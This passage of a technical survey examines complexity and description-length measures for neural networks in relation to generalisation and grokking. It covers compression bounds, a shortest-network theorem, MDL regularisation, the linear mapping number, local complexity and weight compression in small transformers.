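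Larger models have looser bounds in the lower rows because their quantised size grows with the number of weights. At 2 bits per weight, LLaMA2-70B takes about 140 billion bits, or 0.12 bits for each of the 1.2 trillion tokens in the dataset. This is ten times as much as for the 7B model.

The same paper used quantisation to compare memorised and rule-based sequences. The researchers trained GPT-2 models either on integer sequences generated by short arithmetic expressions or on random sequences of the same integers. As they rounded the weights more coarsely, accuracy fell much faster on the random sequences than on the rule-based ones. This fits the idea that memorising answers requires more precise weights than learning a rule.

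Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, studied models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computing. At 4 bits per weight, describing such a model takes 0.2 bits per training token, whatever its size. They also proved a tighter bound. The main penalty in earlier bounds grew with √C, where C is the description length in nats per token. In the new bound it grows with C, which is smaller than √C when C is below 1, and another part of the bound shrinks when the model's loss varies less from token to token.

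They computed the bound for the Pythia models, a public family with 70 million to 12 billion weights, leaving out the largest because it did not quantise properly. The bound improved with model size because larger models had lower training loss, less variable loss and less damage from quantisation. In a typical worked example with 3 bits per weight, test loss can exceed training loss by at most about 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats per token, compared with about 11 for random guessing.

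Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, got shorter descriptions by encoding the training process instead of the weights. At each step, a student network generates numbered batches of text from its own predictions, using a random seed shared by sender and receiver. A teacher network trained on real data selects one batch, and the student trains on it. The sender transmits only the batch number, which takes few bits when the student and teacher make similar predictions. The receiver can repeat the student's training without the teacher.

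For models with 20 training tokens per weight, the code takes close to 1 bit per weight, which gives a tighter bound than a hypothetical 4-bit quantisation that does no damage to the model. Larger models also needed fewer bits to reach a given loss, even when they had a hundred times as many weights. A code with a fixed number of bits per weight could not show this. When Qiu and colleagues trained repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, the description grew faster than the training loss fell. The bound was lowest after about one pass through the data and then rose, which predicts gradual overfitting with further passes.

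These guarantees apply to the student, not to the teacher or to any model already trained in another way. The code never gets shorter, even if the student later forgets something it learned. Like the other bounds in this line of work, the guarantees limit an average loss, so a model with a good bound may still have memorised particular passages.

### A theorem about the shortest network

The bounds above depend on how short a description a trained network has. Chatterjee and Sudijono (2026), in *Neural Networks Generalize on Low Complexity Data*, instead assume that a short program produced the labels, and prove that the shortest network that fits all of them will probably generalise.

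Their programming language resembles a very restricted Python. Variables hold non-negative integers or true-or-false values. A program can assign, compare, add and subtract variables, multiply them by constants, choose between two values with an if statement, and repeat a block with a for loop. To multiply two variables, it has to add repeatedly in a loop.

Any such program can be turned into a network whose units compute max(x, 0), a function called ReLU and written σ(x). Each variable becomes a unit and each statement becomes a few layers. To test whether an integer x is zero, for example, the network computes

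σ(x + 1) + σ(x − 1) − 2σ(x),

which is 1 when x = 0 and 0 for every other integer. A for loop becomes many identical copies of the layers for its block, with a switch that stops the copies from having any effect once the loop should have ended.

The code for networks has ten symbols. It lists the integer weights and biases of each layer in binary, and a repeated stretch can be written once with the number of repeats. A network's description length is the number of symbols in the shortest string that encodes it, so an enormous network can have a short description if much of it repeats. If a program has L statements and V variables, and no variable ever exceeds B, its network has a description length of at most a constant times L³V² log B.

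The proof is a counting argument like the one behind the zero-error bound. Let s be the description length of the network built from the program. The shortest network that fits the data has length s or less, because the program's own network fits the data too. The number of networks this short is at most e^(cs) for some constant c. If two of them disagree on a share ε of inputs, they agree on all n training examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. With n large enough, it is therefore unlikely that any such pair agrees on the whole training set. The shortest network and the program's network do agree there, so they probably give the same answer on nearly all other inputs. On average, the error of the shortest network is at most

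C L³V² ln B / n

for a constant C.

Chatterjee and Sudijono's main example is recognising primes. The training set consists of n random numbers between 1 and N, each labelled prime or not. A program can test a number by multiplying every pair of smaller numbers and checking whether any product equals it. This program needs 11 statements and 9 variables, and no value exceeds N². The error of the shortest network is therefore at most a constant times ln N / n. Always answering "not prime" has an error of only about 1/ln N, so the bound is clearly better than that when n is much larger than (ln N)².

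The constants are large, however. For primes, L³V² is 107,811. If C were 1 and N were a billion, it would take about 93 million examples for the bound to fall below the error of always answering "not prime". Addition modulo 113 needs only five statements and five variables in this language, but with 2,554 pairs and C = 1, the bound is about 6.6, above the maximum possible error of 1. The theorem describes how the error shrinks as data grow, but it is too loose to guarantee low error for a network of the kind used in grokking experiments.

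Chatterjee and Sudijono also extend the result to wrong labels. If a share ρ of the training labels is corrupted, the error of the shortest network that fits them all is at most on the order of ρ + 1/n. Such a network has to memorise the corrupted labels, but this adds only limited error on other inputs.

The larger gap is between the shortest network and the ones that training finds. The theorem assumes the shortest network but gives no method for finding it, and the proof does not show that gradient descent, the usual method of changing weights in small steps, would find it. The guarantee also holds for networks slightly longer than the program's own network, so gradient descent would only have to come close to the shortest. But the networks in the construction are very different from ordinary ones. The prime test has three nested loops, each with about N² copies of its block, so for numbers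 up to 1,000 the innermost block appears about 10¹⁸ times.

### Description length as a training penalty

Training can get closer to the shortest network if description length is part of what it minimises. *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (Abudy, Well and colleagues, 2025) tested this on small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry information forward. It compared an MDL penalty with the L1 penalty, the sum of the weights' absolute values, and the L2 penalty, the sum of their squares.

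L1 and L2 regularisation penalise large weights, but a small weight can still hold a lot of information in its digits. In principle, a network could store its entire training set in one very precise weight. Abudy and colleagues instead write each weight as a fraction and count the bits in the numerator and denominator. The weight 0.02234 is smaller than 0.1 but takes more bits, because it is 1,117/50,000 rather than 1/10. Their penalty also counts the bits for the network's units, connections and activation functions. They add this penalty to the bits needed for the training data to get the length of the two-part code.

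Each task was to predict the next symbol in strings from an artificial language. For each language, the starting population included a "golden" network that reproduces the true probabilities, to test whether the search would keep it. Gradient descent needs a smooth objective, which a count of bits is not, so the search used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes to a population of networks and keeps the ones that score better. It could change both the weights and the architecture, and it ran for up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours on 500 training strings per task.

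The table shows the percentage by which the selected network's test loss exceeded the theoretical optimum. The runs without a penalty limited the network's description length to three times that of the golden network.

| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some a's, then equally many b's | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| Equal runs of a's, b's and c's | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
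| Matched brackets of one kind | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Matched brackets of two kinds | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Nested addition formulas | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Small fragment of English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

The negative value is possible because the test set contains only strings up to a certain length. In every row, the networks selected with L1, L2 or no penalty fitted the training strings better than the golden network did but fitted the test strings worse, as would happen if they had memorised accidental patterns.

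MDL did not always keep the golden network either. For strings with two kinds of brackets, it replaced a golden network of 579 bits with one of 327 bits. The new network needed only about 9 more bits to encode the training strings, so the total fell from about 2,701 bits to 2,457, while the test loss rose by 2%. With only 500 training strings, an approximate network gave the shortest total description. With more strings, its errors would add more bits to the total, while the length of each network would stay the same.

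When Abudy and colleagues fixed the architecture and let the search change only the weights, MDL stayed within 0.8% of the optimum on every task. The other methods also stayed within 0.2% on the two simplest languages, but on the fragment of English, L1 ended 12.7% above the optimum and L2 ended 39.3% above it.

Abudy and colleagues also ran gradient descent from golden networks on the three simplest languages, with L1, L2 or no penalty. All runs drifted away from the perfect solution. The final test loss was at most 1% above the optimum without a penalty, and up to 5% above it with L1 or L2. They tested each penalty at only one strength, and a weaker one might do less damage. The comparison did not include MDL. They describe MDL's advantage as independent of the optimisation algorithm, but they show it only for genetic search, on languages small enough to have known perfect networks.

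Applying the method to large networks would require either much faster genetic search or a smooth approximation to the bit count. Gradient descent can minimise the variational code length that Blier and Ollivier tested, but doing so on CIFAR-10 gave much lower accuracy than ordinary training.

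## The linear mapping number

The linear mapping number (LMN), introduced in *Grokking as Compression* (Liu, Zhong and Tegmark, 2023), estimates how many distinct linear maps a network uses on a set of inputs. The idea is that a network that has memorised its training examples handles them more or less separately and needs many maps, while a network that works by a rule can use the same map for many examples. Unlike the prequential code or intrinsic dimension, LMN requires no retraining and can be computed from the finished weights and some unlabelled inputs.

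### One linear map per region

A ReLU unit, max(x, 0), is on when its input is positive and off otherwise. Once we know which units are on, the network only multiplies by fixed weights and adds fixed numbers, so it computes a single linear map, Ax + b (strictly an affine map, because of the b). The same A and b apply to every nearby input that switches on the same units, and they change only where some unit's input crosses zero. These crossings divide the input space into regions, each with one linear map.

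Chatterjee and Sudijono's zero test, σ(x + 1) + σ(x − 1) − 2σ(x), is a small example. Its three units switch at −1, 0 and 1, which gives four regions. The output is 0 below −1, x + 1 between −1 and 0, 1 − x between 0 and 1, and 0 above 1.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014) explains that the number of regions can grow exponentially with depth because each layer can treat several parts of its input in the same way. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) calls counting the regions "perhaps the simplest" way to measure the complexity of such a network. This method doesn't work for networks with smooth units, which have no switching points and so create no boundaries between regions.

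### How to compute LMN

Liu and colleagues avoid this problem by testing pairs of inputs. If two inputs lie in the same linear region, the output changes along a straight line as we move from one to the other. If they lie in different regions, the output usually bends on the way. We can detect a bend as easily in a smooth network as in a ReLU network.

For two inputs x and x′, they feed the network the points

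x + t(x′ − x)

for 21 evenly spaced values of t from 0 to 1. For each output of the network, they calculate r², the squared correlation between the output and t. It is 1 if the output follows a sloping straight line and 0 if it rises and falls symmetrically. The average of r² over all the outputs is the linear connectivity of the two inputs.

In the tent example, the connectivity of −1 and 0 is 1, because the output rises in a straight line. The connectivity of −1 and 1 is 0, because the output rises and then falls by the same amount. The connectivity of 0 and 2 is about 0.8, even though the path between them crosses two regions, because the output falls to zero by the halfway point and then stays flat. The connectivity of −2 and 2 is 0, although the network applies the same map to both, because the tent lies between them. Connectivity therefore measures how straight the output path is between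 two inputs, which is not quite the same as whether they share a map.

With N inputs, the connectivities form a table with N rows and N columns, with 1s on the diagonal. The next step is to estimate how many groups of connected inputs this matrix contains. A direct count would need a cut-off for when two inputs are connected, so Liu and colleagues use the eigenvalues of the matrix instead. If the inputs fall into separate groups with perfect connectivity inside each, there is one non-zero eigenvalue per group, equal to the number of inputs in it. They take absolute values, since a few small eigenvalues can be negative, and divide by the total to get shares p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. The entropy of the shares, in bits, is

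S = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

and the linear mapping number is

LMN = 2^S.

Suppose there are four inputs in two pairs, with connectivity 1 within each pair and 0 between pairs. The eigenvalues are 2, 2, 0 and 0, so the shares are ½ and ½, the entropy is 1 bit, and LMN is 2, as it should be. If the connectivity within each pair is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 1.5, 1.5, 0.5 and 0.5. The shares are 0.375, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.125, the entropy is 1.81 bits, and LMN is about 3.5. The table gives three other cases.

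| Four inputs | Eigenvalues | Entropy (bits) | LMN |
|---|---|---|---|
| All connected | 4, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Three connected, one separate | 3, 1, 0, 0 | 0.81 | 1.75 |
| Two pairs, connectivity 1 within each | 2, 2, 0, 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two pairs, connectivity 0.5 within each | 1.5, 1.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.81 | 3.5 |
| None connected | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2 | 4 |

LMN equals the number of groups only if every connectivity is 0 or 1 and the groups are the same size. In the 0.5 case, the inputs still form two pairs, but LMN is nearly as high as for four unrelated inputs. A fall in LMN during training can therefore mean that the network uses fewer maps, or only that its output has become closer to linear between inputs that were already in the same group.

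### LMN during grokking

Liu and colleagues measured LMN on three tasks. The first was addition modulo 31. The second was composition in S₄, the group of 24 reorderings of four objects, where the network received two reorderings and had to give the result of applying one after the other. The third was the bitwise XOR of two 5-digit binary numbers, which has a 1 wherever their digits differ and a 0 elsewhere.

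The networks had three fully connected layers with 100 hidden units each and SiLU activations. SiLU is x/(1 + e^(−x)), a smooth function similar to ReLU. The networks were trained on 80% of all possible inputs for 20,000 steps with a weight decay of 0.2, and the other 20% were kept for testing.

On all three tasks, LMN fell steadily after training accuracy reached 100% and before test accuracy did. Training accuracy is constant during this period, so it doesn't reflect the change that LMN measures. The fall in LMN was roughly proportional to the fall in test loss, whereas the weight norm, an older measure of complexity, had a more complicated, curved relation to test loss. In the connectivity matrix for modular addition, inputs were more strongly connected on average just after generalisation (step 7,600) than just after memorisation (step 200).

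After the network had generalised, LMN levelled off for addition and S₄. For XOR it rose again, from about 15 to about 20, and then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the network was switching between two correct solutions. For each digit, it can treat the pairs (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) as four cases, or merge (0,1) and (1,0) to leave three. Across five digits, that makes 20 cases or 15. On this account, the network first uses three cases per digit but handles the symmetry imperfectly, then improves its answers by separating (0,1) from (1,0), and later merges them again.

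The match between the numbers is the only evidence for this explanation, and Liu and colleagues left examining the network's mechanism to future work. The explanation also requires the numbers of cases for different digits to be added together. Every input contains all five digits, so if each combination of cases had its own linear map, the counts would multiply, giving 3⁵ = 243 or 4⁵ = 1,024. LMN averages connectivity over many outputs and might behave more like a sum, but the paper does not show this.

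A more serious gap is the lack of a comparison with a network that keeps memorising, such as one trained on random labels or one trained without weight decay until it stalls. All three networks went on to generalise, so the experiments show that LMN falls while a network groks, but not that LMN can be used to tell which of two finished networks memorised.

The result also depends on where in the network LMN is measured. The figures above cover the network from the first hidden layer to the output, so the 21 points are mixtures of two sets of hidden activations rather than two inputs. When measured from the embeddings (the lists of numbers that stand for the input symbols) or from the second hidden layer, LMN settled soon after memorisation and showed no sign of the later generalisation. Liu and colleagues explain that the embeddings have not yet been processed, while the second hidden layer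 is so close to the output that it mostly follows the training curve. This explanation is reasonable for a three-layer network, but it leaves open which layer to use in a deeper one.

### LMN and Kolmogorov complexity

Liu and colleagues call LMN a promising candidate for the neural-network version of Kolmogorov complexity. They argue that if we replaced a network with a collection of linear maps and used the input to choose among them, the information in the collection would be roughly LMN times the size of one map.

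LMN does not measure how many bits each map takes. In the paper's own network, a map from 100 hidden units to 31 outputs contains 3,131 numbers, or about 100,000 bits at standard precision. The answers to the roughly 769 training pairs for addition modulo 31 take about 3,800 bits. Even with an LMN of 1, the description would be 26 times as long as the table of answers, and rounding every number to 8 bits would still leave it more than six times as long. Multiplying LMN by the bits per map also leaves out the bits needed to specify which map applies to which input. "Compression" in the paper's title therefore means fewer maps or maps closer to linear, rather than a shorter description. Liu and colleagues also presented the work under the title *Grokking as Simplification*, which describes it better.

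The number of maps also doesn't follow the length of the shortest program, even roughly. Two ReLU units are enough to compute the function g, where g(x) = 2x for x up to ½ and 2 − 2x from there to 1. Applying g 20 times gives a zigzag with 2²⁰, or more than a million, linear pieces, although "apply g 20 times" is a very short description. The same growth with depth makes region counts so large in general. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* suggests that the repetition in such functions may help deep networks to generalise.

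Conversely, a single linear map can contain a lot of information. Liu and colleagues count it as an advantage of LMN that a linear network always has a value of 1, whereas its weight norm can take any value for the same function. But a linear map with at least as many input features as there are training examples can generally fit any labels, so it would memorise random ones with an LMN of 1. Miller and colleagues found grokking in linear regression, where LMN would be 1 before, during and after the rise in test accuracy.

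LMN also depends on the sample of inputs, and it can never exceed the sample's size. If no two inputs are connected, the same network has an LMN of 100 on a sample of 100 inputs and 1,000 on a sample of 1,000. Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on a sample in this way.

LMN is low before training starts. In these experiments, a network with random weights is nearly linear, so its inputs are strongly connected even though it has learned nothing. A two-part code handles this case because it also counts the bits needed to send the labels given the network. An untrained network has a short description, but all the labels must still be sent. LMN has no such term, so LMN comparisons only make sense between networks that fit the training data equally well.

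*Grokking, memorization, and generalization*, a 2023 discussion between Kaarel Hänni and Dmitry Vaintrob on the forum LessWrong, misleadingly calls LMN "a linear programming complexity measure". Linear programming means finding the largest or smallest value of a linear quantity under linear constraints, but computing LMN involves only straight-line fits and eigenvalues.

### Where the regions are

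In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) also use the ReLU regions, but measure how densely they are packed around particular inputs. They call this density the local complexity. To estimate it, they take a small step forwards and backwards from an input along each of 25 random orthogonal directions, which gives 50 points around it. They pass these points through the network layer by layer and count the units that are on for some points and off for others, because the boundaries of those units run through the neighbourhood. The neighbourhood has to be small because the layers distort it, which makes the count unreliable.

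In most of Humayun and colleagues' runs, local complexity first fell, then rose until the network fitted the training data, and later fell again. During this second fall, boundaries moved away from the training and test points and collected around the decision boundary, where the network's predicted class changes. They call this region migration, and also saw it in a transformer learning modular addition, as it grokked.

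On image tasks, however, the late fall in local complexity accompanied a rise in accuracy on adversarial examples, which are images changed very slightly to fool the network. When ResNet18, a standard network, was trained on CIFAR-10, migration began only after test accuracy had levelled off. Accuracy on adversarial examples started to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly reached ordinary test accuracy after 200,000. Humayun and colleagues call this delayed robustness and treat it as a form of grokking. This delay makes local complexity harder to use for telling memorisation from generalisation, because the network already generalised while local complexity around the data was still high.

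Their experiments with random labels are closer to the comparison missing for LMN. They trained networks on increasing numbers of randomly labelled MNIST digits. With more labels to memorise, the rise in local complexity lasted longer and region migration came later. Region migration still happened even though there was no rule to find, so a fall in local complexity does not show that a network has begun to generalise. Batch normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each unit using the current batch of examples, weakened region migration or prevented it. In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet with batch normalisation, local complexity kept rising and regions did not migrate. Networks of this kind classify new photographs well, so generalising doesn't require a late fall in local complexity either.

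The theory that has followed also leads to robustness more than to test error. Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, replace the count with an average density. They add a little random noise to each unit's switching point and ask how much boundary one should expect to find near an input. To a close approximation, this is

the sum over units of E[‖∇z(x)‖ × ρ(z(x))],

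counting a unit only where it affects the output. Here z(x) is the unit's input before its threshold, ‖∇z(x)‖ is how steeply that changes with x, and ρ is the probability density of the noisy threshold. A unit contributes most if it is close to switching and responds steeply. Patel and Montúfar prove that local complexity, up to a constant, limits how much the network's output varies over the data, which is why they connect it to adversarial robustness. They also show that networks whose internal representations have few dimensions have lower local complexity.

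Region density works poorly for comparing networks of different sizes. *Are All Linear Regions Created Equal?* (2022) found that it grows steadily with model size and concluded that it is unsuitable as a measure of a trained network's complexity. Past the double-descent peak, it would therefore often rank networks in the wrong order, as counting parameters does. *Beyond Progress Measures* (2025) calls methods based on local complexity often overly complex and impractical, and proposes tracking the test loss instead. This is simpler but requires held-out labels.

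In *GrokAlign*, Walker, Humayun and colleagues (2025) study the content of each linear map rather than the number of maps. In a ReLU network, the matrix A of a region describes how each output responds to each part of the input. They call the network aligned at a training input x if every row of A is a multiple of x. They prove that if b is zero and the size of A is limited at the training inputs, a network with the lowest possible loss is aligned at those inputs. In their account, alignment causes grokking, and region migration is how it appears geometrically. Penalising the size of A at the training inputs made networks grok much sooner than weight decay did. LMN could miss a change in alignment because it depends on whether paths between inputs are straight, not on which linear maps the network applies.

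Local complexity is still in use. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) estimates it from the distance between a network's internal activations and the nearest switching points. LMN seems to have had less follow-up. In *A Two-Phase Perspective on Deep Learning Dynamics*, de Mello Koch and Ghosh (2025) link it to local complexity summed over the whole input space and say that both keep falling after memorisation, but their experiments measure mutual information. In *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency*, Cueto-Mendoza and Kelleher (2026) describe LMN as capturing the compression that precedes generalisation, but measure accuracy per unit of energy. Liu, Zhong and Tegmark hoped to test LMN on a broad range of tasks and architectures, but the evidence for it still comes mainly from their three small tasks.

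## Compressing the weights of networks that grok

A fall in LMN does not show that a network can be described in fewer bits. DeMoss and colleagues measured description length more directly by compressing the weights of small transformers at many points during training, after removing detail the networks could do without. The compressed size rose as the networks memorised and fell as they generalised.

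### Deciding what counts as noise

Plain bzip2 gives an almost flat curve because most of the file is noise. Each 32-bit weight uses 23 bits for its mantissa, which adds up to 5.2 million bits in the one-layer transformer. If the network replaced a stored table of 17,400 bits with a rule of a few hundred bits, the saving would be only about 0.3% of those 5.2 million bits.

DeMoss and colleagues point out that no general procedure can decide whether a piece of information is random, so there is no general way to remove the noise. They started from a 2014 study in which Scott Aaronson, Sean Carroll and Lauren Ouellette simulated the mixing of two liquids. The three researchers coarse-grained each state of the simulation by smoothing and rounding it, then compressed the result. The compressed size rose and then fell as the liquids mixed, but the amount of smoothing was arbitrary. DeMoss and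 colleagues instead used the loss function to decide how much to coarse-grain the weights. They count a detail of the weights as noise if removing it hardly changes the training loss, much as JPEG discards detail in a photograph that people do not notice.

The formal version is algorithmic rate-distortion, which Nikolai Vereshchagin and Paul Vitányi developed in 2004. For a network with weights θ and training data D, the quantity of interest is

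min { K(θ̂) : |L(θ, D) − L(θ̂, D)| < ε },

where θ̂ is a candidate set of coarse-grained weights, K is Kolmogorov complexity, L is the average training loss and ε is the limit on how far the loss may move. In words, it is the length of the simplest set of weights that fits the training data about as well as the original does. Compressing θ̂ gives an upper bound on it.

An untrained network has almost no complexity by this definition. It assigns roughly equal probability to each of the 113 possible answers, so its loss is close to ln 113, about 4.7 nats. Setting every weight to zero would barely change that loss, so nearly the whole file counts as noise. The complexity can rise only once the network has fitted something that coarse-graining would destroy.

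### The algorithm

The procedure has two settings, τ and Δ, and repeats these steps:

1. Split each weight matrix into its singular components. These are simple matrices, each built from one column and one row, that add up to the original. Each has a strength, its singular value. Keep the strongest components until they make up a share τ of the total strength, and drop the rest.
2. Round all remaining numbers to a grid with spacing Δ.
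3. Measure the training loss of the simplified network, and reject the attempt if the loss has moved by ε or more.
4. Otherwise compress the result with bzip2 and note the size.
5. Pick new values of τ and Δ and try again, keeping the smallest size found.

Bayesian optimisation, a search method that uses past attempts to choose the next one, picks the settings. If a matrix has singular values 6, 3 and 1, τ = 0.85 keeps the first two components, which hold 90% of the total. All the matrices share one τ, but a matrix with most of its total in a few components loses more components than one with its total spread more evenly.

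Dropping components saves space because k components of a matrix with m rows and n columns take k(m + n) numbers, while the whole matrix takes mn. The transformer has a 128 × 512 matrix leading into its middle layer. Storing it whole takes 65,536 numbers, while 13 components take 8,320. Above 102 components, the split form takes more numbers than the whole matrix, so the algorithm keeps the matrix whole.

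### Training networks to be compressible

DeMoss and colleagues also changed the training so that networks would contain less information. They treat a positive weight with maximum size λ and precision δ as holding log(λ/δ) units of information. Weight decay reduces λ, but halving λ saves only one bit per weight and leaves δ unchanged.

To use δ in training, they added noise to the weights, a method Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp studied in 1993. At every step they added independent random noise of size δ to each weight, computed the loss and its gradients with the noisy weights, and applied the gradients to the original weights. The network cannot depend on digits smaller than the noise, so those digits should be safe to round away later. They set δ to 0.01 for addition and multiplication and to 0.001 for subtraction and division. A weight of size up to 1 then needs about 7 bits when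 δ is 0.01 and about 10 bits when δ is 0.001.

Information can also be spread over many weights at once, in the singular values of a matrix. DeMoss and colleagues therefore added a penalty on the spectral entropy,

H = −Σ sᵢ ln sᵢ,

where sᵢ is the share of the i-th singular value in the total. The quantity e^H is the effective rank, roughly the number of components that matter, and comes from the same calculation as LMN. Shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1%, for example, give an effective rank of about 1.2. Doubling every weight in a matrix leaves the effective rank unchanged, so the penalty does not simply reward small weights.

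### Complexity rises and then falls

DeMoss and colleagues trained transformers on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113. They used one-layer transformers trained on 20% of the input pairs for addition and multiplication, and two-layer transformers trained on 30% for subtraction and division. They compared networks trained without regularisation, with weight decay alone and with their full regulariser, which combines weight decay, noisy weights and the entropy penalty. The main curves are averages over six random seeds.

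Complexity rose while the regularised networks memorised the training pairs, peaked around the time they had finished, and fell as test accuracy rose. In the unregularised networks, which never generalised, complexity rose in the same way but stayed high. Effective rank also fell in the regularised networks and stayed near its maximum in the others. The full regulariser produced the lowest rank, the smallest compressed size and the smallest total of model bits and data bits.

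A weaker compressor can hide the pattern. When DeMoss and colleagues left out the first step and only rounded the weights, the compressed sizes were about twice as large. The networks with the full regulariser still showed the rise and fall, but those with weight decay alone did not show it clearly for addition and subtraction, even though they grokked.

The networks are still large after compression with the better method. DeMoss and colleagues report compression 30 to 40 times better than naive approaches. If "naive" means plain bzip2, the one-layer networks compress to somewhere between 130,000 and 240,000 bits, or seven to fourteen times the size of the table of answers. The bound on test error only rules anything out below about 7,400 bits, and all of their bounds are vacuous. They reply that they did not aim for the tightest bound and that the whole table has only 12,769 entries, compared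 with about 15 trillion tokens for a large language model. This is fair, but it means the evidence lies in how the compressed size changes during training, not in the size itself.

### How much misfit the limit allows

Most of the results use ε = 1, which is a generous limit. A perfect fit has a loss of 0 and guessing has a loss of 4.7, so coarse-graining may undo about a fifth of what the network learned about its training set. A network that has memorised all 2,554 answers could be reduced to guessing 540 of them while still giving the others a probability of 1, or it could give every right answer a probability of 0.37. Correcting the errors would take up to 3,700 extra bits, many times the length of the program for the rule.

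DeMoss and colleagues repeated the measurement with other values of ε. A larger ε necessarily gave smaller sizes, but complexity still rose and fell. The slack allowed by ε makes a memorising network look simpler than it is, so it cannot explain why the unregularised networks stayed complex.

They say that, under the MDL principle, the best value of ε is the one that gives the shortest two-part code. At the sizes estimated above, that value would be so large that the whole network would be thrown away, so ε = 1 is a practical choice rather than one derived from MDL.

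A subtler problem is that the limit depends on how confident the network is. The margin is the gap between a network's output for the right answer and its highest output for a wrong one. When margins are wide, the outputs can change a lot without changing the loss much. The compressed size can then fall because margins have grown, even if the outputs depend on as many components as before.

Mehendale and Chopra (2026), in *Subspace Crystallization in Grokking*, found this in a network with one hidden layer, trained with squared error on addition modulo 97. They counted how many of the first layer's 128 components they had to keep to preserve 99% of test accuracy. The count dropped from 110 to 65 soon after the network generalised, while the margins more than quadrupled. The number of components needed to keep the outputs within 10% stayed between 122 and 127. A network trained on random labels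 needed 123.

Their one-layer transformer, which has the same widths as the one DeMoss and colleagues used for addition, behaved differently. Before it generalised, it needed 27 to 53 components per matrix to keep its outputs within 10%, and afterwards only 8 to 13. The fall in complexity in the original experiments is therefore probably a real simplification, at least for the one-layer transformers.

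### Regularisation as a rival explanation

In the original experiments, the networks that generalised were also the ones trained with regularisation, which could have produced the low complexity and the generalisation separately. This concern is greatest for the full regulariser. Its entropy penalty pushes matrices towards low rank, which the first step of the algorithm exploits, and its noise makes weights easy to round, which the second step exploits. Within a single run, complexity rises and then falls while the penalties stay constant, which is better evidence than the difference between regularised and unregularised networks. But penalties take time to act, so they could still cause some of the later fall.

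Weight decay alone lowers rank. Mehendale and Chopra trained transformers with the same weight decay and learning rate as DeMoss and colleagues. By step 4,000, weight decay had shrunk the random starting weights to 2% of their original size, and the effective rank of the matrix leading into the middle layer had dropped to about 60% of its starting value, whether or not the network later grokked.

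Measuring only from step 4,000 onwards gives a cleaner test. Of 30 transformers trained with a weight decay of 1, 29 generalised within 25,000 steps and one never did. Another six, trained with weaker weight decay, also memorised without generalising. Effective rank fell by about 60% in the transformers that generalised and by 15% to 23% in the seven that did not. The successful networks had as many components as the failed one with the same weight decay until they generalised, after which they had far fewer. The original experiments lacked this comparison, although only one failed network had matching weight decay, and effective rank only partly determines the compressed size.

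The network trained with squared error shows that a network can generalise with almost no drop in rank. Without weight decay, it grokked at about step 12,700, and its effective rank later fell by 15%. With a weight decay of 0.1, it grokked at about step 13,400, and its rank fell by only 0.5%. The late fall depended mostly on the optimiser. When Mehendale and Chopra continued training the same networks with different optimiser settings, the effective rank ended anywhere between 95 and 118, so two networks that start from the same generalising weights can end with quite different ranks.

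Theory does not settle how necessary regularisation is for generalisation. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (Boursier and colleagues, 2025) attributes the jump in generalisation to weight decay slowly reducing the weight norm. *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* (2025) describes an optimiser that finds generalising solutions with large weights, without constraining the norm. Running the full compression algorithm on networks trained this way, and on regularised networks that have memorised random labels, would separate the effect of regularisation on compressed size from the effect of generalisation.

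### Does compression cause the generalisation?

Mehendale and Chopra tested whether simplification comes before grokking and whether forcing it early helps, as should be the case if simplification drives grokking. Every transformer that grokked had memorised its training pairs by step 250, but test accuracy reached 95% anywhere from step 6,500 to step 21,000. Effective rank fell most steeply about 900 steps after test accuracy reached 95%, however late that was. The fall usually began while test accuracy was still rising, when it was about 34% on average, and in 28 of 29 networks it did not begin before accuracy had reached 10%.

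They then limited the rank of a matrix throughout training by writing it as a product AB with a narrow middle dimension. This factorisation changes how the matrix trains even without a rank limit, so they compared each run with one that used a full-width product. The table shows how many of five seeds grokked within the training budget, and the average step at which they did.

| Limit on rank | Middle-layer input: grokked | Average step | Embedding: grokked | Average step |
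|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (product of full width) | 5 of 5 | 14,100 | 5 of 5 | 18,050 |
| 32 | 5 of 5 | 14,350 | 1 of 5 | 15,750 |
| 24 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 | 4 of 5 | 16,312 |
| 16 | 3 of 5 | 16,417 | 0 of 5 | – |
| 8 | 1 of 5 | 12,500 | 0 of 5 | – |

The final solution needs only about 13 components of the first matrix and 8 of the second, so every rank limit except 8 was high enough for the first matrix. Limiting the rank still did not reliably make generalisation happen earlier, and often prevented it. The averages exclude the seeds that failed, and five seeds is a small sample, as the odd result for the embedding at limits of 24 and 32 suggests.

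The comparison with a full-width product is important because factoring a matrix can itself speed up grokking. In the network with one hidden layer, writing the first matrix as a product, with no limit on rank, brought grokking forward from about step 12,500 to step 1,667. Limiting the rank to 64 then delayed grokking to step 2,450, but compared only with the ordinary network, the limit would have appeared to speed it up fivefold.

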